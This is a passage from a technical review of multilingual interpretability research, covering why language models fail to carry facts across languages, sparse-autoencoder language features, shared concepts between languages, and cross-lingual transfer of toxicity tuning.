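Even comparing models with dictionaries of equal width may be unfair, since a larger model probably has more to represent. But using a larger dictionary for the larger model would bring back the two opposing biases in the Claude comparison, because a larger dictionary splits features more finely and covers the weaker languages better. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for instance, used about 65,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B, all learned mainly from English text.

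Researchers could improve the design by training several dictionaries of different widths for each model, all on text balanced across languages, and comparing models where the reconstruction error is the same in each language. They could also train a single crosscoder on two model sizes, since it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model and can therefore handle activations of different lengths. The models would need a common tokenizer so that their tokens line up.

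The models should come from one family, with perhaps five sizes trained on the same text in the same order, and several random starting points for each size. Training a deep, narrow version and a shallow, wide version at one of the sizes would test the effect of depth. The amount of translated text should be the same for every model, because Leino and Tiedemann found that adding sentence pairs seemed to reduce the overall number of language-specific neurons but had little effect on the number of shared ones. The BLOOM family comes fairly close to this design, with five sizes and public checkpoints, although some checkpoints are corrupted.

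The most informative comparison would be between checkpoints of a large and a small model that predict Chinese equally well. The large model reaches a given level of skill earlier in training, so researchers could pair one of its early checkpoints with a late checkpoint of the small model. If the two share equally, size matters only because it helps a model learn the weaker language. If the larger model still shares more, researchers could check whether the overlap between English sentences and their English rewordings also increases with size. A similar increase there would suggest more abstract concepts, while an increase only between languages would need another explanation. If the larger model shares less, the parameter-saving argument is right, and larger models share more only when their better knowledge of the weaker languages outweighs this effect.

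## Where sharing breaks down

When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 answers "多伦多" (Toronto). Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, applied the logit lens to the model's middle layers and found "Ottawa" there, so the model seems to have retrieved the correct city before giving the wrong answer.

Language models often fail to carry a fact from one language to another. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found this in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, which tested models in 13 languages on 10,000 facts about countries. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) gave a multiple-choice test to OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English. It answered 46.7% of questions correctly in nine high-resource languages and 37.5% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. The share of facts it got right in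 all 12 languages was only 1.7%, compared with 5.3% for Qwen-2.5, a more multilingual model of about the same size.

Even these low figures are evidence that the languages share some knowledge. If the answers in each language were independent, OLMo-2 would get a fact right in all 12 languages at most $0.467^9 \times 0.375^3$ of the time, or about 0.006%. The actual rate is about 300 times higher. Some of the difference is because certain questions are easy in any language, but twelve separate stores of knowledge would be unlikely to agree so often.

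### Missing, weak or lost at the output

When a model answers a factual question correctly in English but incorrectly in Chinese, it may have tied the fact to English text, so the features that the Chinese question activates don't retrieve it. The question may instead activate the right shared features, but too weakly for the correct answer to outrank a competing one. Or the middle layers may represent the correct answer, but the last layers may fail to convert it into the right Chinese word.

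| Failure | Middle layers on the Chinese question | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing shared feature | Nothing that represents the answer or leads to it | Adding the feature from an English run, or more training |
| Shared feature too weak | The right features at low activity | Strengthening the features already active |
| Output failure | The right answer, about as strong as in English | A change to the last layers alone |

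Multiplying a feature's existing activity can distinguish a weak feature from a missing one, because it strengthens a weak feature but leaves an activity of zero unchanged. Inserting the feature from an English prompt can't distinguish the two, because it could repair both. Even an activity of zero doesn't prove that the feature is missing, since the feature may be hidden in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

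### Facts in two invented languages

We rarely know in which languages a fact appears in a commercial model's training text. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, controlled this by training small models, mostly with about 2 million parameters and six layers, on invented facts in two invented languages. The facts are the cities and years in which people were born and died. Each language is a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, usually with five templates for each kind of fact. The two languages share no template tokens, but names, cities and years look the same in both.

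The training text states some facts in both invented languages and the rest in only one. If these were English and Spanish, the text might include "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" but no Spanish sentence about her birth. Blum and colleagues test the model on the Spanish templates and on an English template they left out of the training text for this fact. They vary the share of facts stated in both languages from 0% to 30%.

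The models scored above 99% when tested in the language in which they had learned a fact, and between 40% and 100% in the other language. Trouble producing the answer can't explain the gap, because "Berlin" is the same token in both languages.

To see how the successful models differed, Blum and colleagues compared the activations just before the answer. Their language unification score is

$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

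where $X$ and $Y$ are the activations for sentences that state the same fact in each of the two languages, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is their average cosine similarity. If sentences about Alice Brown's birth have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.4 between languages, the score for that fact is 0.5. A score near 1 means that changing the language matters no more than changing the wording.

Across training runs, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. That doesn't prove that separate representations cause the failures, because stating more facts in both languages raises both the score and the accuracy. But the timing is some evidence that they do. Early in training, models that later transferred poorly went through a stage in which the similarity between sentences depended mainly on their language rather than on the facts they stated.

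### When a fact gets two representations

Blum and colleagues propose that a model separates two languages when language is *informative* and *extractable*. Language is informative if identifying it helps the model predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model that identifies Spanish can improve its predictions before it has learned anything about a particular person. Language is extractable if the model can easily identify it, as with Greek, which has its own alphabet.

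To vary informativeness, the researchers added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. In one version, the additions made each city and year equally common in both languages. In the other, they went to the language in which that city or year was already more common. Transfer was worst in the unbalanced version. Balancing helped even when the training text stated no fact in both languages, so a model can form a shared representation without translated facts.

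Chance differences between the languages might also explain why one model transferred all the years but not all the cities. There were 100 cities but only 20 birth years and 30 death years, so each year appeared more often and the differences were proportionally smaller.

To vary extractability, or how easily the model can identify the language, the researchers changed the tokenizer. With one token per word, any template word identifies the language. With one token per character, the model has to read more text to identify it. Transfer was best with character tokens and both languages in lower case, and it got worse when one language's templates were in capitals. The comparison is fairly clean because the sentences were otherwise identical, but capital and lower-case letters are different tokens, so the capitals also reduced the number of tokens the languages shared. Shared tokens might help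 transfer for some reason other than making the language harder to recognise.

Neither training for ten times as long nor using ten times as many facts improved transfer. Blum and colleagues also report that making the models ten times smaller or larger made no substantial difference. Even the largest had only about 20 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about the gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model. The experiments do show that, in models of the same size, a shared representation can depend heavily on the training text.

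The researchers also looked for a similar pattern in four open models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Vocabulary overlap correlated with factual consistency between English and other languages, with an average correlation of 0.69 (range 0.43 to 0.85). But when the source language was Chinese or Japanese, overlap explained at most 0.2% of the variation in accuracy. Overlap therefore can't be a general explanation, though it may be part of the explanation for languages that share many tokens with English.

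### When shared tokens have different meanings

Languages that share few tokens also tend to differ in grammar, script and amount of training text, as Arabic and Hindi differ from the European languages in BLOOM. To isolate the effect of shared tokens, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 models, each on English and one of six other languages. For each language pair, they varied only which tokens the two languages shared. Each model had 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

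A tokenizer turns each piece of text into a number. For example, the piece "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish, normally gets the same number in English and Spanish. The researchers gave the Spanish "pie" its own number. This changes what the languages share without changing how the text is split or how often each piece occurs.

They ranked the shared tokens by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them in the two languages, then classified the top half as similar in meaning and the bottom half as dissimilar. They trained models that shared all of these tokens, only the similar ones, only the dissimilar ones, or none.

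The researchers finetuned each model on English examples of a task and tested it in the other language. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%:

| Second language | All shared tokens | Similar meaning only | Dissimilar meaning only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
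| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, the models barely transferred what they had learned. Shared tokens helped in every language even when their meanings were dissimilar. Tokens with similar meanings helped about as much as dissimilar ones for Spanish and German, and more for the other four languages, especially Arabic, even though they made up only 10% to 20% of the text. Those with dissimilar meanings made up as much as 80%.

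Extractability can explain why even misleading overlap helps, since any shared token makes the languages harder to tell apart. But it can't explain why a few tokens with the same meaning help more in distant languages. These tokens seem to connect the languages in a way that other shared tokens don't. In Chinese and Arabic, many of them are English words in otherwise Chinese or Arabic text.

Sharing tokens with dissimilar meanings also distorted the representations in the middle of these models. In the Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili models that shared only such tokens, the shared tokens had *more* similar representations in the two languages than tokens that meant the same thing. The models had aligned the languages by token instead of by meaning. Researchers who count active features could mistake this for shared meaning. The Spanish and German models apparently got enough information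 from context to correct much of the effect.

Kallini and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so small differences in the table may be noise. Their models are also small. Large models do share features between English and Chinese, but this doesn't conflict with the experiment, because no commercial model has completely separate vocabularies. Chinese web pages contain digits, punctuation and English names, which also appear in English text.

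### Locating the failure in Llama

Blum and colleagues designed their invented languages so that the failure could not occur at the output stage, but in a real model it could occur at any stage. Wang and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank all tokens and recorded where the correct answer ranked in the question's language and in English. In Llama 2, both versions of the answer began to rise at about layer 12. At about layer 28, the English version began to fall, while the version in the question's language kept rising.

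When the model answered incorrectly, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, but the wrong answer overtook it in the late layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly in the transition to the target language.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, reach a different conclusion about Llama-3.2-3B. They tested the model on 477 facts in six languages, with prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is", and it got 21.3% of the examples right. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared at about layer 21, but the correct word in the question's language never became the top prediction. In the other 78.3%, the lens never showed the correct English answer as the top prediction.

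These numbers make the two studies look harder to reconcile than they are. Wang and colleagues focused on questions that the model answers correctly in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every error. The 78.3% therefore includes facts that the model doesn't know in any language, as well as answers in some shared form that the lens can't decode as an English word. It probably overestimates how often the model knows a fact but can't reach it from another language.

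Wang and colleagues' own repair also gives a lower estimate of output failures. For each language, they used questions the model had answered correctly to fit a linear function that predicts the final activation from one a few layers earlier. They then replaced the last layers with this function. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, a net reduction in errors of only about 15% in each model. A linear function may be too simple to repair every output failure, so the true share could be higher, but the last layers don't seem to account for most wrong answers.

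### Weak pathways and missing ones

Lu and colleagues used interventions to test both of the failures they proposed. They first gave Llama the English answers and asked it to translate them. It was right 56.1% of the time, far more often than when it had to recall the facts. The MLP neurons in layers 22 to 27 were active in both tasks, but their activation patterns were quite different (average cosine similarity 0.5).

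They then averaged the activations for translation prompts, subtracted the average for factual questions, and added the difference at layer 21. Among cases where the correct English answer had already formed, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. Because the intervention comes after the model has retrieved the fact and contains nothing specific to it, this is strong evidence that many of these errors were output failures.

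To study the earlier failures, the researchers examined a step in which the model, given an English prompt, brings a word for the relation, such as "religion", to the final position. At layer 16, this word was the top prediction for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages, so the step also occurs outside English, but less reliably.

Putting five worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap, as did adding a "recall vector" at layer 3. This vector is the average activation from prompts with such examples. The attention heads that matter most for recall in English also became more active. Together, the two interventions raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

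The recall vector is an average over many relations and languages, so it can't supply a specific fact such as the main religion of Thailand. The model must already have had many of the facts it failed to recall, along with some route from the question to the answer. This suggests that the errors the vector repaired came from weakly activated features rather than missing ones. However, some of the gain may simply come from getting the model to answer immediately with a single word, which a model that only continues text may not otherwise do. Worked examples make that format clear, and they worked better than the recall vector.

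Some failures begin even earlier, when the model processes a name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that replacing the subject of a question with its English name, while leaving the rest in the original language, improved both accuracy and consistency between languages. If a model answers a Chinese question about Canada's capital correctly when the country is written "Canada" but not when it is written "加拿大", it has the fact and can process the question, but it doesn't link the Chinese name strongly enough to the stored information about the country.

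Training can also improve access to facts that the training examples don't contain. Von Rad and colleagues compared several ways of finetuning models on parallel questions. Consistency improved most when they trained a model to give the same options similar probabilities in different languages. On facts outside the training set, the proportion that OLMo-2 answered correctly in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, and for Qwen-2.5 from 5.3% to 11.8%. But Qwen hardly improved when it had to write an answer without seeing options. Choosing "渥太华" from a list is easier than producing it, so consistency on multiple-choice questions can improve while the output stage remains weak. This fits the failures that Harrasse and colleagues traced in Arabic, Chinese and German, where finetuning changed the late layers most.

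### Features that belong to one language

A model needs some features that its languages don't share, or it couldn't choose which language to write. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences in ten languages. They scored feature $s$ for language $L$ by

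$$\nu_s^L=\mu_s^L-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I\neq L}\mu_s^I$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activity in language $L$ and $K$ is the number of languages. In most languages, one feature per layer scored far above the rest, and a few languages had two.

The score favours features with high activity in general. A feature that averages 20 in French and 12 elsewhere scores 8, while one that averages 5 in French and is silent elsewhere scores only 5. It is therefore important to check what happens when the features are gone. Deng and colleagues removed everything in the activation along a feature's direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$:

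$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{d}}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Removing a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on other languages. In some layers, removing both French features worsened prediction of French text by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, perhaps because one can partly make up for the loss of the other.

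Spanish was an exception. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it harmed the model's performance in both languages. So some of these features are shared by a group of related languages, which is consistent with Boguraev and colleagues' finding that grammatically distant languages share less.

These features respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as that of the current word. When a Spanish sentence ended with a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature was more active on that noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The effect was larger in deeper layers. The last layers need a signal for the language of the surrounding text to choose the next word.

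### Why 503 is not a count of shared concepts

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* introduced the SAE-LAPE method, which measures how often a feature is active instead of how strongly. It finds the fraction of tokens in each language on which the feature is active, rescales these fractions to add up to 1 and computes their entropy. This is similar to the multilingual score of Harrasse and colleagues, but it counts tokens instead of sequences and the entropy isn't scaled, so the maximum for the study's 15 languages is $\ln 15$, or about 2.71.

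Two further rules determine much of the selection. A feature must be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples in some language. The method then assigns it to every language in which it is active at least half as often as in its most frequent one. For example, a feature might be active on 30% of French tokens, 20% of Italian tokens and 4% of tokens in each of the other 13 languages. SAE-LAPE would assign it to French and Italian, since 20% is more than half of 30%. Its entropy is about 2.33, so it would look almost universal if judged by entropy alone.

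In Llama-3.2-1B, the method assigned 540 features to one language and 503 "language-shared" features to two or more, out of about 2 million features in the dictionaries for the model's 16 layers. The model could have more than 503 concepts in common between languages, because the method's 10% threshold excludes features that are rarely active. Each token activates 32 of the 131,072 features in a layer, so an average feature is active on about 0.02% of tokens. The threshold is about 400 times higher. A feature for smallness or the Golden Gate Bridge would never meet it, however many languages the feature responds to.

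The 503 features are therefore the very common ones, which are more likely to concern punctuation, sentence structure or other general properties of text. The count also includes both features assigned to two languages and features assigned to all 15. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the same property can be counted several times.

Features assigned to nine or more languages are mostly in the early and middle layers. Those assigned to two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers, as are those assigned to only one. This roughly matches the pattern of shared middle layers followed by more language-specific output.

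The same study suppressed the features assigned to all 15 languages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With the strongest suppression, perplexity rose by 10% to 20% in the eight languages that Llama officially supports and by 15% to 26% in the other seven. Less well supported languages may depend more on these shared features, or the model's predictions in them may be easier to disrupt.

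### Korean kings and words without a translation

Some of the features assigned to one language seem to represent knowledge about a particular culture. Two Korean features have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, and a Portuguese one responds to the word for Brazil. These might be concepts that the model has only in one language.

The selection rules make it unlikely that the feature responds only to text about King Sejong. Each Korean feature has to be active on more than a tenth of the Korean tokens and in nearly every Korean example, most of which have nothing to do with him. Another language model, GPT-4.1, generated the labels from only the texts on which each feature was most active. In tests, such labels accounted for an average of only 64% of the cases in which a feature was active. "Korean text, especially about King Sejong" would probably be a better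 description.

These features also don't show how a model handles a word with no close translation, because "King Sejong" is easy to translate. The Portuguese "saudade", a longing for someone or something absent, would be a better test. Researchers could compare the features active on the word with those active on an English description of the feeling. If the model builds the meaning from shared features for longing and absence, most of those features should be active on both. If a feature specific to Portuguese carries part of the meaning, suppressing it should make the model worse at explaining "saudade" in English but not change how it uses ordinary Portuguese words. Researchers would need to check the ordinary words because the feature might only signal that the text is Portuguese.

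## Whether shared features show that models represent abstract concepts

Anthropic treats the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between English, French and Chinese as evidence of "conceptual universality", a common abstract space where meanings exist and thinking can happen before the model puts the result into a particular language. This is a stronger claim than saying that the same features are active in all three languages, because words can be linked across languages without any concept behind them, as when a phrase book links "small" to "petit" and "小".

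"Concept" can be used in a fairly modest sense to mean an internal state that stays the same when the wording changes, differs when the meaning changes, and lets the model do tasks that depend on the meaning, such as finding an opposite or giving a definition. These experiments don't test the separate question of whether a model understands smallness as a person does.

The argument for concepts in this modest sense runs as follows:

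1. The same feature is active on a text and on its translations.
2. The texts have no tokens in common, so the feature can't be responding to spelling.
3. Changing the feature changes the output in the right way in each language.
4. Therefore the feature stands for the meaning and not for particular words.

For simple words such as "small", the three premises have good support. But each could be true for a reason that undermines the conclusion.

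### Whether it is really the same feature

"The same feature" means the same entry in a dictionary, and a dictionary can merge things that the model keeps apart. Suppose a model had one direction for smallness in English and another for smallness in Chinese, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. A single entry halfway between them would miss only

$$\sin^2\frac{\theta}{2}=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}=\frac{1-0.9}{2}=0.05$$

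or 5% of the squared length of either direction. The dictionary for Haiku has an average error of 21.7%, so a merger like this could easily go unnoticed. However, two directions that similar have most of their content in common anyway. If their similarity were only 0.2, the halfway entry would miss 40%, and training would have a much stronger reason to give each its own entry.

Merging makes languages look more alike than they are, while splitting makes them look less alike. *DECODE* (2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead. A smallness feature might therefore be inactive on certain Chinese phrases even if the model represents smallness there as usual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the lack of a clean feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the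 variable, because the layer, dictionary size or training text may be wrong. It isn't clear whether the errors that overstate similarity or those that understate it are larger in Haiku's dictionary.

The labels are another source of error. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) notes that one description can fit many features, so two features labelled "small size" may do different things. It also cites evidence that automatic labels score about as well on features from randomly initialised models as on those from trained models. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concept it names.

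But the argument has support beyond the labels. Intersection over union counts dictionary entries regardless of their labels. When researchers replaced Haiku's smallness features with features labelled as heat, its answers in French and Chinese matched what the labels would lead them to expect, and a badly wrong label would probably have led them to expect the wrong word. The labels may still be too broad or too narrow, and the unnatural strength needed in the synonym experiment still weakens the third premise.

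### Topic or meaning

A chemistry paragraph and its translation will both activate features for chemistry, while an unrelated paragraph about football won't. The overlap between translations could therefore come from features that represent a text's topic but none of its specific content.

Girrbach and Akata (2025) give this worry a mathematical basis in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. A topic model describes each text as a mixture of themes, and each theme as a set of words that tend to occur together. Girrbach and Akata derive the training objective of a sparse autoencoder from a topic model, and conclude that the autoencoder's features are thematic components rather than directions for steering a model.

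The paragraph measurements in Haiku can't show whether the shared features represent meaning or only topic, because the unrelated paragraphs in the baseline differed in both. A better baseline would keep the topic and change the claim, as in "The reaction releases heat" and "The reaction absorbs heat." If the features active on the first sentence in English overlapped equally with those active on the Chinese translations of both, the measure would be detecting only the topic.

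Other evidence is harder to explain by topic. "Small" and "large" belong to the same topic, but Haiku has to distinguish them to answer a question about opposites. Llama has a feature for plural number that responds in several languages, and plural number isn't a topic. Girrbach and Akata's derivation shows that dictionary training suits themes, but some features could still be more specific. The overlap between whole paragraphs probably comes from both themes and more specific features.

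### Averaging a concept over five languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested for concepts shared across languages without using a dictionary of features. They prompted Llama 2 7B with five example translations and a new word to translate. They then patched activations from one such prompt (the source) into another (the target).

In one example, the source prompt asks for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token, one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

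| Layer where they copied the activation | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The middle row shows that the output language can change while the concept stays the same. At this position, the model seems to determine the output language before it brings in the word to translate.

Two explanations fit this pattern. The model might represent "book" the same way whatever the input language, then use a separate decoder for each output language. Or it might represent "book" differently in each language and have a separate routine for translating from each language into each of the others. Ten languages would require 10 decoders in the first case and 90 translation routines in the second.

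To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took prompts that translate the same word from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each into a different language. They averaged the activations at the word's last token. In the French-to-Chinese prompt, they then replaced the French word's activation with this average, from a chosen layer onwards.

Suppose again that each activation is the sum of a part for the concept, $\mathbf{z}_C$, and a part for the language, $\mathbf{z}_l$. The average is then

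$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{l}\left(\mathbf{z}_C+\mathbf{z}_l\right)=\mathbf{z}_C+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{l}\mathbf{z}_l$$

If the languages share one code for "book", averaging keeps that code at full strength and mixes only the language-specific parts. If each language instead had its own unrelated code, the average would contain five codes, each at a fifth of its strength. None would be the French code that a French-to-Chinese routine needs, so the translation should get worse.

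The model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability when the replacement was an average across languages than when it came from a single source prompt, as long as the replacement started somewhere in layers 0 to 15. Averaging over five prompts with different example words but the same pair of languages brought no improvement, so the gain seems to come from combining languages and not simply from smoothing out differences between prompts. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, because the model is less likely to misread a word in all five languages than in one.

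Chinese was both an input language in the average and the language of the answer, so some of the gain might have come from the Chinese input contributing a signal for the Chinese word itself. This can't explain the whole result, because the model also gave the right Chinese word with high probability when the replacement came from a single German-to-Italian prompt.

A follow-up experiment avoided this problem and tested more than translation. The researchers put averaged activations into a prompt for a definition. For definitions in English, none of the source words or their translations were in English. According to a program that compares the meanings of texts, the resulting definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those the model wrote when prompted normally, or closer. This weakens the phrase-book comparison, because a phrase book can't define the words it matches.

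Averaging across languages also improved translation in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. This is good evidence against a code entirely tied to one language. It doesn't rule out a mostly shared code with a small language-specific component, because an average would preserve the shared part. The test words were simple, and many name things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which might depend more on the language.

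### The possibility of a hidden English word

The averaging experiment doesn't show whether the common code represents the concept of a book or the English word "book". If Llama 2 first converted the German "Buch" and the Russian "книга" into the English word, the activations for the two words would match just as well. Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors from English work better than vectors from other languages, which gives this possibility some support.

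The best reply to this objection is that a model Harrasse and colleagues trained without English still had shared middle layers. English therefore can't be necessary for sharing, though the shared layers in Llama or Claude may still depend on it, since both were trained on a great deal of English text.

English words with two meanings would allow a more direct test. French uses "léger" for "light" in the sense of "not heavy" and "clair" for "light" in the sense of "not dark". If a model converts both into the same English word, they should have similar middle-layer activations, and its definition of "léger" might sometimes mention brightness. If the model represents meanings, the activations should differ clearly, even when the surrounding text doesn't indicate the meaning.

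A representation that responds to both "petit" and "小" and helps the model give the right opposite and a definition does much of what we would expect of a concept, even if it developed from the English word "small". That origin might bias it towards the way English divides up sizes. Such a bias would be a reason to doubt that the concept is neutral between languages, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is a concept.

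### How much depends on translated text

A model could connect "small" and "小" without learning anything about size, even though the two words share no tokens. The web contains many bilingual pages, and the model could learn from them that the words appear in matching places.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests this idea by comparing models trained from scratch on a web corpus with and without the documents that contain more than one language. These documents made up only 2% of the corpus, but removing them lowered the models' translation scores by 56% (measured by BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with a reference translation). Performance on reasoning and on questions that cross languages stayed about the same.

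Only 14% of the mixed-language documents, about 0.3% of the whole corpus, contained translations. Adding these documents back restored translation performance to 91% of its original level. Models evidently need translated text to translate well, but they can use information across languages without it. This agrees with Leino and Tiedemann's finding that the share of translated sentences had little effect on the overlap between English and Finnish.

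Training on translations may still strengthen the connection between languages. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on each document joined to its translation with models trained on the two separately. Joining them helped models use information common to the languages, but did not consistently improve language understanding on its own.

Languages may share features because a filter missed short translations in the training data, or because a model trained on several languages has to process them with the same parameters. Training a separate model for each language removes both possible causes.

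### Comparing models that know only one language

The August 2026 comparison in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* took this approach. Its main part used nine Goldfish models, one for each language, each with 125 million parameters and its own vocabulary and training text. The researchers found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training text.

The study measures how similarly the models arrange sentences with centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, let $X$ contain one model's activations, with one row per sentence, and $Y$ the other model's activations for the translations in the same order. Subtract the average from each column. The table $K_X=XX^{\top}$ then records how each sentence relates to every other sentence in the first model, and $K_Y$ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables:

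$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K_X,K_Y\rangle}{\lVert K_X\rVert\,\lVert K_Y\rVert}$$

Here $\langle K_X,K_Y\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the score unchanged, because a rotation doesn't alter how the sentences relate to one another.

For example, two models might each have only one number per activation. If one model gives three sentences the values 1, 1 and −2 and the other gives their translations 2, 2 and −4, the score is 1. Shuffling the second list to −4, 2 and 2 lowers the score to 36/144, or 0.25. Mismatched sentences can score above zero by chance, so the study needs a shuffled baseline.

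For whole sentences, matched translations had an average score of 0.78 in the last layer, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. The score was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and it was generally higher for languages with similar syntax. Comparing the activations for individual words and their translations gave lower scores, 0.38 for matched words and 0.03 for shuffled ones.

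The increase appeared at every step in the amount of training text, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models also became larger between 10 and 100 megabytes, but model size can't explain the increases before and after that step. Five models from different research groups, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, gave a similar result, with an average score of 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

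A few directions in which the activations vary a lot can make CKA high, so the researchers also tried to convert one model's activations into another's. They fitted a rotation on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences and applied it to new ones. With the rotation, the closest match in the other language was the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

The researchers then used the same rotation to move facts between models. For example, the English model was given a prompt about the capital of France, and the German model was given a German prompt about another country's capital. They replaced the German model's activations for the country with rotated English activations for "France". Across five target languages, the probability of the capital from the English prompt rose in 66% to 85% of cases. It rose in 76% to 98% of cases when the activations came from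 the target model itself, and in about 50% when they were random.

The study counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, even from 1% to 2%, as flipping the model's prediction. The researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language, so the percentages may be slightly too high. Still, the rotation seems to carry information about particular countries, which a vague similarity of topic would not explain.

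These results considerably weaken the objection about translated text. The models saw essentially no translations and shared no parameters, yet they arranged sentences in similar ways. A likely reason is that people write about the same world in every language, so France is related to Paris in both English and German text. The similarity between the Chinese and Arabic models can't come from English, since neither model learned it to any useful extent.

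But models can have similar arrangements without sharing features. Without the rotation, the English activations tended to push the German model *away* from the intended answer, and the researchers needed translated sentences to find the rotation. Dumas and colleagues could average activations from several languages in Llama 2 without any rotation. Training on several languages together therefore seems to add a common set of directions to an arrangement that training on each language alone would produce anyway.

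### Training in English and testing in other languages

If a model uses the same concepts across languages, what it learns in one should affect its behaviour in the others. Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it when speaking another. The gaps in factual recall show that this often fails, but some changes in behaviour carry over well.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models to prefer non-toxic text using about 24,600 pairs of examples, all in English. They then gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic replies in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table gives the average chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic:

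| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The smaller effect in the larger models probably isn't evidence that they share less across languages. To save computation, the researchers adjusted less than 2% of the trainable parameters in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but adjusted all of them in the two smallest models.

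In mGPT, Li and colleagues used an English toxicity probe to find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promote toxic text. Suppressing these neurons lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also made them less active in every language, which links the change in behaviour to neurons that the languages share.

It is less clear that those components represent toxicity. One of the neurons the researchers list mainly promotes ordinary words for women and girls in several languages. Suppressing it could lower toxicity by making the model avoid a subject, so part of what carries over may be a topic. The text also became less fluent after training, by the researchers' measure.

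The improvement in mGPT was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Across languages, it correlated at 0.73 with how well the model's activations could match sentences to their English translations, as we would expect if the effect depends on shared representations. But the languages that improved least also had little training text, which could affect both measures. Transfer also depends on the task. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training mostly in English made models worse at answering questions in other languages.

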